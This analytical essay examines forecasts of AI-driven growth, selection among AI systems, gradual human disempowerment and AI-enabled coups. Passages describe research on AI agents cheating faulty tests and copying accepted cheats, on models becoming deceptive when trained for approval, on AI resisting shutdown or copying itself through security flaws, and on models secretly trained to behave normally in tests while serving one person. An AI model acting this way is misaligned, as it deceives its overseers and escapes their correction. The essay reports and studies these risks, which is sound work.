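*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The theorists therefore disagree mostly about how long the bottlenecks will last, which can't be determined from the models alone.

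Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios in which AI adds about 0.1% a year to output (Daron Acemoglu), growth reaches 18% after 20 years of automation (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh), or growth reaches 30% or more by the end of the decade (Leopold Aschenbrenner). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, and a modest one in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

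In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, and that rate would double incomes in about 15 years. They think double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, enough buyers and investment, no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and explosive technological progress from automated research. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

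The condition about spending also matters for selection. If AI-run firms produce ten times as much and their prices fall by nine tenths, their revenue stays the same, and so does their ability to outbid others for land, energy or capital. An AI-run industry's physical output could grow explosively while its share of the economy stayed the same.

Surveyed experts expect even less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected US growth of 2.5% a year. Morningstar reports that if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.3% by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, while the median AI expert expects 3.7% and 5.3%. Some economists pointed out that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build. These forecasts may be too low, because respondents may have anchored on historical growth,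 which the survey displayed prominently. The researchers raised this possibility themselves, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

Growth of 30% a year seems possible eventually, but these estimates give little reason to expect it by the early 2030s. Selection within a single industry can be fast without such growth, because leading firms can grow by taking their rivals' customers.

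### Is AI speeding up AI research?

We can already observe one part of the case for explosive growth, automated research, and the leading laboratories have reported different results. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. We would expect this if research has weak links, meaning steps that limit the pace of the whole process.

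But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true, because if research gets harder as the field advances, AI might contribute a lot while only keeping progress at its old pace. Things may also have changed since the report, as Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the laboratory's formal assessment.

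The evidence for acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there examining internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further.

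The doubling is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

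If one developer's research speeds up and another's doesn't, the resulting gap produces selection only if the faster developer can turn better models into customers and capital before the others catch up. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping competitors move faster. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could copy some of what it knows. If they could, part of any lead would disappear once they learned those details.

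## What happens when AI systems themselves compete?

Anthropic's redactions protected knowledge that a rival would still have had to put into practice. A trained AI model is much easier to reproduce, because it is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run an exact copy. Firms can't copy themselves nearly this well. The Indian textile plants, for example, kept only about half of the practices that consultants had taught them.

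AI systems also change faster than firms. A model can pass on what it learned in use, which organisms mostly can't, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI can improve by design instead of relying on useful random mutations. AI systems help build their successors, as at Google DeepMind, so the traits of one generation can influence the next.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI will meet the three conditions for selection that economists have applied to firms: variation, a link between traits and growth, and persistence. Hendrycks expected AI to evolve extremely fast because millions or billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime.

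But the number of generations doesn't by itself determine how fast selection works. Copying a model a million times makes no difference unless the copies run, which takes chips, electricity and usually a paying customer. Perfect copying also produces no variation for selection to work on.

### Hendrycks's selfish AI

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options. They may rarely use them, but they do better when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. Customers and rival companies then copy the more successful agents. Similarly, an AI system that is awkward to switch off will tend to outlast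 one that is easy to switch off.

Hendrycks concluded that the most influential AI systems would probably be selfish, even if some developers built altruistic ones, because competition would push firms to delegate more decisions to whichever systems performed best.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that this conclusion depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and often kill the ones that attack humans. AI developers likewise decide which models to copy and which to retire. Boudry and Friederich call such systems domesticated, but add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI to be lethal. They agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral", copying itself without human control and competing for resources.

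In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They are much less reassured by breeder scenarios, however. Farmers bred cattle for traits such as milk, which didn't affect how well they could control the animals, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. That is true, but chess programs can only move pieces, so they are weak evidence about systems that manage bank accounts and write software.

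They also object that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users may select for virality or for evading filters even if the developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and that many breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that all AI converges on one type. This works if their tastes differ, but breeders who all need to make money may select for the same traits.

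The breeder argument therefore rebuts Hendrycks's claim that selfishness is the default, but it doesn't rule out what Assadi calls an evolutionary future. Even if every firm chose its AI systems deliberately, the combined result could still be one that almost nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce such unintended outcomes.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that developers test complex AI by its behaviour, and these tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. Such copying removes one obstacle to the feral case, though it isn't evolution yet.

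### Ely and Szentes's model

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) work out what could happen if buyers in an ordinary competitive market couldn't fully see what their machines were doing. Their model has profit-seeking firms, a fixed supply of electricity, and machines that can produce either consumer goods or more machines. A machine's software determines how many copies it makes before it starts on consumer goods, and every copy gets the same software. Firms choose how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug one.

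Suppose, for example, that there are 100 units of electricity, and N machines together produce 400N/(N + 100) units of output per round. Machines wear out after one round. With 100 machines, output is 200 units, of which 100 replace the old machines and 100 go to consumers. No other number of machines leaves consumers with more.

Now a software error produces one variant machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself, on average, and 0.9 units of consumer goods. If a machine sells for the same price as a unit of consumer goods, the variant's owner earns as much as before and has no reason to scrap it. Variants increase by 10% a round, while ordinary machines only replace themselves. If all machines get equal electricity, variants go from 1% of machines to half in about 48 rounds. By then, nearly 200 machines share the same total electricity, and consumption has fallen from 100 to about 58.

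Variants that make even more copies can spread in turn. The process can stop at 300 machines, where each has only enough electricity to produce one unit of output. That unit is its own replacement, so consumption is zero. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if a small number of machines with altered software can't outgrow the rest. The zero-consumption equilibrium is stable because no machine has enough electricity to make more than one copy.

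Whether the economy can avoid this depends on how transparent the AI is:

- If buyers can see each machine's software perfectly, the market can set a price of zero for machines that make too many copies. Firms then give such machines less electricity, and they don't spread. A stable equilibrium with efficient production exists, although it requires the right prices.
- If buyers can't see the software at all, every machine sells at the same price, and only the zero-consumption equilibrium is stable.
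- If buyers see a slightly inaccurate measure of how many copies a machine made, the zero-consumption equilibrium is still the only stable one, however small the inaccuracy.

The last result is the surprising one. Suppose the measurement error is never larger than a, and let G(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. A normal machine makes one copy, so buyers know something is wrong only if the measurement exceeds 1 + a. Suppose they then scrap all of that machine's copies. For a variant that makes h copies, the average number that survive is

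h × G(1 + a − h).

This equals 1 when h is 1. When h rises slightly above 1, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the chance of detection at first rises much more slowly because errors close to the maximum are rare, so some small bias is always advantageous.

Ely and Szentes don't calculate how fast making extra copies would spread. Suppose errors go up to 10% and become steadily rarer towards that limit. A variant that makes 1% too many copies gets caught 0.5% of the time, so it grows by about 0.5% a round and needs about 930 rounds to go from 1% of machines to half. If errors only go up to 1%, the fastest-growing variant needs about 92,000 rounds, which would take about ten years at one round an hour and 92,000 years at one round a year. In this model, near-perfect transparency may not prevent the collapse, but it can delay it greatly.

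The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error up to 10% were equally likely, buyers would catch the same 1% variant 5% of the time. Its growth factor would be 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, and it would die out.

Two other assumptions matter even more. The first is that machines install their own software on their copies and people can't change it. A firm that could wipe each new machine and install a checked version would end the process. The second is that buyers judge a machine by a single measurement. A real firm could average the records of thousands of related machines and easily find a 1% bias.

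The model also leaves out collective action. Consumers own the electricity and could stop the machines by withholding it together, but each takes the market price as given. The theorem identifies which equilibria are stable but doesn't show that an economy would move from the good one to the bad one. The model is best read as a warning about letting AI systems pass on their own software unchecked, rather than as a forecast.

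### Can competition between firms keep AI honest?

Selfish AI might do well inside a firm and still ruin the firm. George Price's identity, now called the Price equation, can separate the two effects. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies a version of it to organisations that use AI agents. If z is a trait and w is the number of copies that each agent leaves, then

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z between groups) + average of Cov(w, z within groups).

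The bars mark averages, and Δ is the change over one round. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agents or groups with more of the trait leave more copies. The equation assumes that copies keep the trait unchanged.

Suppose two firms each run 100 AI agents. Firm A has 80 honest agents, and firm B has 20. Cheating agents look more productive to their managers, so each firm copies them more than honest ones. But customers prefer firm A, so it expands.

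| | Honest agents: copies each | Cheating agents: copies each | Honest share before | Honest share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1.3 | 1.5 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Firm B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 20% | 15.2% |
| Both firms | | | 50% | 57% |

Honesty declines in both firms but rises by 7 percentage points overall. In the Price equation, selection between the firms adds 10.2 points and selection within them subtracts 3.2.

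This can't last if the copying rates stay the same. The overall honest share peaks at about 66% after four rounds, when firm B has almost disappeared. After that, competition between the firms can do little to raise the honest share, while cheaters keep spreading inside firm A. By the tenth round, honest agents are in the minority. For them to stay in the majority, firm A would have to change which agents it copies, or new honest firms would have to keep entering the market. Harré therefore emphasises rules within organisations, such as penalties that increase with repeated violations.

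Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology. Such reasoning does apply there, but the equation holds whichever trait spreads, so whether selfish AI gets copied more is an empirical question.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025) tested something close to this question in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to win over an audience. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, each of whom compared two texts and chose one.

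El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to write more like the text that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of each text. They then pitted the trained models against the untrained versions on new material and had GPT-4o check the texts for deception and other harmful content.

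The headline results are striking. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. However, the first two pairs combine results from different training methods or models. The gains are also percentage points above an even split, while the rises in deception are relative to low starting rates. The results for text feedback alone are easier to interpret:

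| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Texts with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. But Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no extra customers, so persuasion may not fully explain the change. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation didn't on average.

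The gain in persuasion carried over to human raters, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. El and Zou didn't test whether people would still prefer them after the product arrived. A simulated buyer can't discover that a "silicone" watch case is made of something else, return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise made-up claims. Larger models might be better at persuading people honestly, or better at deceiving them without detection, and we can't tell which from an experiment on two small models.

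*Moloch's Bargain* is decent evidence that selecting for approval can increase deception when the audience can't check the facts, but much weaker evidence about markets with repeat customers.

### Cheating that spreads without selection

Bad behaviour can also spread among AI agents when nobody is selecting for it. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. They were told not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

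Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

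These figures come from one OpenAI model, which Vaid used for most of the experiments. Some other models were also susceptible, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

The cheating spread through imitation rather than market selection, since the models' weights never changed and no agent got more copies, customers or computing power because it cheated. Imitation can spread a practice much faster than market selection does, as it did with hybrid corn, but the practice may also fade faster. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the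 first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, barely above that 32%.

Imitation could lead to selection if developers trained new models on the accepted work, or if customers kept the agents with the highest pass rates. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would make later models cheat more.

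## Would competition cost people their economic power, and then their political power?

Competition could cause people to lose their influence even if every AI agent were honest. If the agents did exactly what employers asked and charged less than people do, employers would switch to them, and most people would lose their wages along with the power to strike or quit. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people would then lose political power too. Their title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. *The Intelligence Curse* makes a similar argument by comparing AI with oil.

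### Why institutions serve people now

People influence institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have even more influence because institutions need them. A café serves people who have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. Governments collect more tax from educated workers, so they have a reason to build schools. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order.

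Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at about 70% of GDP and labour's share of income at about 60%, and describe the labour share as stable for over a century. Consumer spending is still about 68% of GDP. The labour share depends on the measure, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for businesses outside farming fell from about 64% in 2000 to about 54% in 2025. Most of that fall came before generative AI. Consumer spending held up because households also live on investment income, government payments and borrowing. A falling labour share therefore doesn't automatically end consumers' influence over the economy, though it does favour people who own investments over people who don't.

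### How competition would replace workers

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect firms to replace people. The most obvious is competitive pressure. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers, a firm that insists on human approval will fall behind.

AI is also easier to scale up, since a firm can copy a model instead of waiting years for another accountant to train. Investors will prefer firms that can grow this way.

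Gaps in regulation can favour AI even when it costs more than a worker's pay. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year but costs the employer $60,000 once payroll taxes and insurance are included. Replacing the worker with an AI system that costs $55,000 a year would save the employer $5,000.

The last reason is that people stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace, which can make the expectation self-fulfilling. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will study it, and firms will stop training junior translators. Ten years later, few good human translators will be left, and customers will turn to AI even if it improved less than everyone expected.

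*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that large office-based firms will replace staff with AI from the bottom up. They would first hire fewer juniors, which requires no layoffs, then wait for a recession or a bad quarter to cut existing jobs. Middle managers would go next, and eventually executives. The essay acknowledges that unions, regulation and sceptical managers could slow this down. Judging by the Indian textile mills, managers can ignore a profitable change for years.

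There may also be a long intermediate stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI suggests, the work may stop reflecting human values even though humans still officially do it.

### When wages hold up and when they fall

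AI that is better than people at everything would not necessarily make human work worthless. Suppose a bookkeeping job takes a person an hour and an AI system six minutes, and an hour of AI time earns $100 in drug research. Using the AI for the bookkeeping costs $10 in lost research, so a client would pay a person up to $10 to do it instead. If AI research becomes worth $1,000 an hour, the person can charge up to $100. Because of this comparative advantage, wages can rise as AI improves, as long as AI time stays scarce and valuable. But if companies build so many chips that an hour of AI time costs $1, the person can charge only ten cents for the same job.

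Wages can also hold up in work that only people can do. When AI makes other things cheap, customers have more money left for work that still needs a person. Some customers may also prefer a human teacher or nurse. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that parents may want human teachers but nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools. That assumes parents and voters have already lost their money and influence, which is the point in dispute.

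Wages depend heavily on how long some tasks still need people. In simulations by Korinek and Suh, if the share of tasks that need people keeps falling towards zero, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. If that share falls sharply and then levels off, wages plunge and later recover.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, whom *The Intelligence Curse* cites, explains how wages could fall below what people need to live. AI adds a vast number of workers, who have to share the available machines and land. We can illustrate this with a standard production function,

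Y = T^0.1 × K^0.3 × L^0.6,

where Y is output, T is land, K is capital and L is labour, counting people and AI together. The exponents are only illustrative. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to T^0.1 × K^0.3 × L^−0.4. The rent on a plot of land is proportional to Y/T.

| Change, with the amount of land fixed | Wage | Rent on land |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | falls by 60% | 4 times higher |
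| 10 times the labour and capital | falls by 21% | 8 times higher |
| 1,000 times the labour and capital | falls by 50% | about 500 times higher |

Better technology would raise wages, but in this model it raises rents by the same proportion. In the last row, an hour's wage rents a thousandth as much land as before, whatever happens to technology. People need land to grow food, and AI doesn't, so people could starve on a wage that would keep an AI system running. Technology could prevent this if it greatly reduced the amount of land needed to feed a person.

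The outcome therefore depends on what limits the supply of AI. If chips are the limit, AI time stays expensive and people can find work that isn't worth an AI's time, although a shortage of chips would hurt people who need computing power for their own jobs. If land or energy is the limit, people have to bid against AI for things they need to survive. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), by Goldstein and Salib, sets out these conditions. It adds that explaining a task to a person might eventually cost more than the work is worth, in which case even comparative advantage wouldn't get anyone hired.

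### Losing a share and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs.

Suppose people's total income rises from 100 to 300 while the rest of the economy grows from nothing to 9,700. People have three times as much money, but their share of the total has fallen from 100% to 3%. This fall would be easy to overlook, since incomes and public services would both be improving. Now suppose food, housing and heating used to cost people 20, and demand from the AI economy makes them 20 times more expensive. They now cost 400, which people with 300 can't afford. A smaller share of total income can therefore make people poorer in absolute terms by raising prices, even if nobody's income falls.

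According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on LessWrong, the other 9,700 would go to people by default, because people own the capital. AI systems could invest on their owners' behalf, and the government could tax any wages that AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, a few people would get extremely rich and most would lose influence, but humanity as a whole would not lose influence. The critique estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

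One of the paper's authors replied that people can receive income in name without controlling it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in how the money is spent. Another reader pointed out that English kings lost their powers through a civil war, a beheading and the overthrow of James II, which sounds more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Owners might likewise fight for control long before it became a formality. The critique seems right that an economy without human workers can still have human owners, though that would do little for people who own nothing.

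### How the losses could reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues think that if governments taxed AI to support everyone else, this would only move the problem from the economy to politics. Today a government that mistreats its citizens risks losing their taxes, their work and their service in the army. If citizens lived on payments from the state, the state would gain economic leverage over them instead. AI could also take over much of the work of police, soldiers and officials, which would leave fewer people who could refuse orders and would make coups easier.

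In the debate over the LessWrong critique, the critic asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state. Someone defending the authors replied that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The same theft or policy mistake does much more damage when nobody can go back to work.

Culture might not protect people either. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write and spread most of what people read, harmful ideas could survive without healthy human followers. An AI company could also use its profits to promote the view that restricting AI is backward and to lobby for looser rules, and so earn still more.

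This argument shows that the three losses could feed each other, but rich and politically powerful citizens can also use one kind of power to protect another. The argument holds only if the economic loss starts before citizens use their votes to prevent it.

### What oil states show

*The Intelligence Curse* tests the political part of the argument against rentier states, which live on income from outside the domestic economy, such as oil exports, and depend little on their citizens' work. Oil provides about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. The essay predicts that governments will become more like rentier states as they come to rely on taxes from AI companies.

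But not all rentier states neglect their citizens. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essay quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

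*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, wrongly groups Oman and Saudi Arabia with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers feared an uprising, so they provided public services to win support. *The Intelligence Curse* doubts that the threat of revolt would have this effect with advanced AI, because surveillance and cheap drones could remove it. Rulers who provide services out of fear can also stop once they no longer feel threatened.

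Norway is a more encouraging case. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country remains a democracy. It already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom the essay also cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already quite democratic did not. If AI income works like oil income, existing democracies may be safer than the phrase "resource curse" suggests.

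The comparison with oil states may understate or overstate the risk to citizens. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to educate people for other work, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. AI might remove both reasons to care about citizens. But the government owns the oil in a typical rentier state, whereas private companies own most advanced AI.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

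Goldstein and Salib base part of their August 2026 reply on that difference in ownership. They point out that Hazem Beblawi, one of the economists behind rentier-state theory, was writing about income from abroad. He wrote that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient" to make a rentier state. A government that taxes privately owned AI at home still needs the owners to cooperate. If they refused to pay or threatened to stop production, the government would lose revenue, just as it does when workers strike.

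This is a good objection to treating every AI economy as an oil state. But a country that sold AI services to the rest of the world would earn much of its income abroad, so Beblawi's theory might fit it better. Taxation also gives leverage only to the people who pay, so if 1% of citizens owned all the AI, the government would have a financial reason to listen to that 1%.

Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution can spread ownership, because people can invest the money they receive. They add that elected leaders need a majority of votes whoever owns the AI. In their example, a single private company owns all AI labour. Most voters would gain from seizing or heavily taxing it, so a leader who wanted to stay in office would have a reason to do so, even though it would hurt growth.

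These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim about owners' leverage. Voters will find it hard to seize companies whose owners can shut down production at will, and if seizure is easy, the owners' cooperation doesn't matter much. Once the government has seized the AI, it also owns the asset that funds it, which Goldstein and Salib say is what makes oil states different. State ownership can turn out well, as it has in Norway, but that outcome depends on Norway's elections rather than on taxpayers' leverage.

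Their argument about consumer demand is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues fear that markets will increasingly serve AI-driven activity instead of people. But if AI companies earned 90% of all income, and the government took 60% of that and gave it to the public, people would receive 54% of all income this way, plus the 10% they earned elsewhere. With that 64%, they could buy nearly as large a share of output as US consumers do now. Firms would still have to make things people want, even if no people worked for them.

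But the calculation assumes a very large tax. Whether people could keep their economic power through redistribution depends mostly on whether they could keep their political power once they no longer had jobs.

### Would democracy last long enough?

Pensioners are some evidence that people could still be supported if they no longer worked. In a comment on *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reader asked why modern economies support so many people who don't work, if institutions care only about those who are useful. Another reader replied that workers care about their relatives. Pensioners also vote, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. But no country has tried supporting nearly everyone this way, and governments that pay pensions still depend on workers.

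Goldstein and Salib discuss a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite fears revolution and offers to share its wealth with the poor. The poor don't believe the offer, because the elite could withdraw it once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take away. But if AI made revolution impossible, the elite would lose this reason to share, and might also find it easier to take the vote away.

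Goldstein and Salib respond that technology might also make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state. I would not want to rely on this for protection, and the same weapons would give a government an excuse for more surveillance. They also suggest that AI agents with their own goals might demand redistribution from their rulers, but the agents might want it for themselves rather than for people.

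A faster fall in labour's share of income would also leave voters less time to respond. If the share fell from 55% to 15% over 20 years, a country with elections every four years would have about five chances to respond while most voters still had some economic power. If it fell that far in three years, there might be no election in that time. *Position* therefore recommends that governments pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, though a later government could still repeal them.

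Giving people capital might support them for longer than an annual payment would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state could use AI taxes to give everyone money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Their income wouldn't depend on each year's budget. A hostile government could still confiscate the investments, but it would have to take property from the whole population, which is harder than letting a benefit shrink with inflation.

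The evidence from oil suggests that established democracies have a reasonable chance of making such a change in time, if replacement takes decades. It offers little reassurance to people in autocracies, whose rulers could gain the income from AI without first having to win an election.

### Would people resist?

Most of these scenarios include surprisingly little conflict. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. Job losses might also lead people to organise, vote for restrictions or sabotage AI systems, all of which could slow the process.

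Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in 1830–1834. More recent cases include hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt training data and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

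People might act before AI replaces them. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which fear or expectation of advanced AI changes society enough to change the course of AI. People who expect mass unemployment, for instance, could act to prevent it. Reactions would also differ between places. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, so it might avoid some of the damage.

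The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that AI could help governments predict and suppress protests. They also propose countermeasures, including taxes on AI, required human oversight and limits on AI ownership of property. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it. Still, they say much more about why resistance might fail than about how it would start or what would make it succeed.

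Jedlička's examples of resistance don't settle this, because people can resist and still lose. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing movements were often short-lived. The writers' strike is more relevant, since the writers won limits on how studios could use AI. They were able to win those limits because studios still needed people to write scripts.

That suggests people can resist effectively only for a limited time. They have little reason to revolt while they still have good jobs, and a strike would have little effect once nobody needs their work. As a crude illustration, suppose the strength of resistance is the share of economic power people have lost multiplied by the share they still have. It is 0.09 when they have lost a tenth, peaks at 0.25 at half, and falls back to 0.09 at nine tenths. Votes could extend the time people have to resist, and so could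 a few essential tasks that only people can do, because a strike by those workers could stop everything else. An uprising that comes too late could make matters worse. Jedlička warns that suppressing one can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

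## Would coups, propaganda or lobbying act before markets do?

An uprising can also come too late because somebody has already seized the government. Leaving aside misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend), the LessWrong commenter who objected to *The Intelligence Curse* thought humanity was more likely to lose control through a coup, propaganda or lobbying than through economic decline.

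The commenter added that the remedies might be quite different. Taxing AI companies and giving everyone shares would do nothing about a military AI system secretly loyal to one general, and inspecting that system would not provide anyone with an income.

### How a few people could take over a state

Coup plotters usually need help from many people. Soldiers have to occupy the right buildings, officials have to carry out the new orders, and everyone involved has to keep the plan secret. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could do this work instead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper about AI systems that companies use internally, also contrasts the many conspirators in a traditional coup with the small group an AI-enabled one would need.

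Suppose each member of a plot has a 5% chance of betraying it, independently of the others. A plot with 100 members stays secret 0.6% of the time, and a plot with five members 77% of the time. Real plotters pick people they trust, so large plots stay secret more often than this, but every extra member still adds some risk.

Military AI that openly put a head of state's orders first could replace those people, but an AI's loyalty could also be hidden. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve that person when it mattered. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Years later, an army might install a system that was loyal to that person without anyone else knowing.

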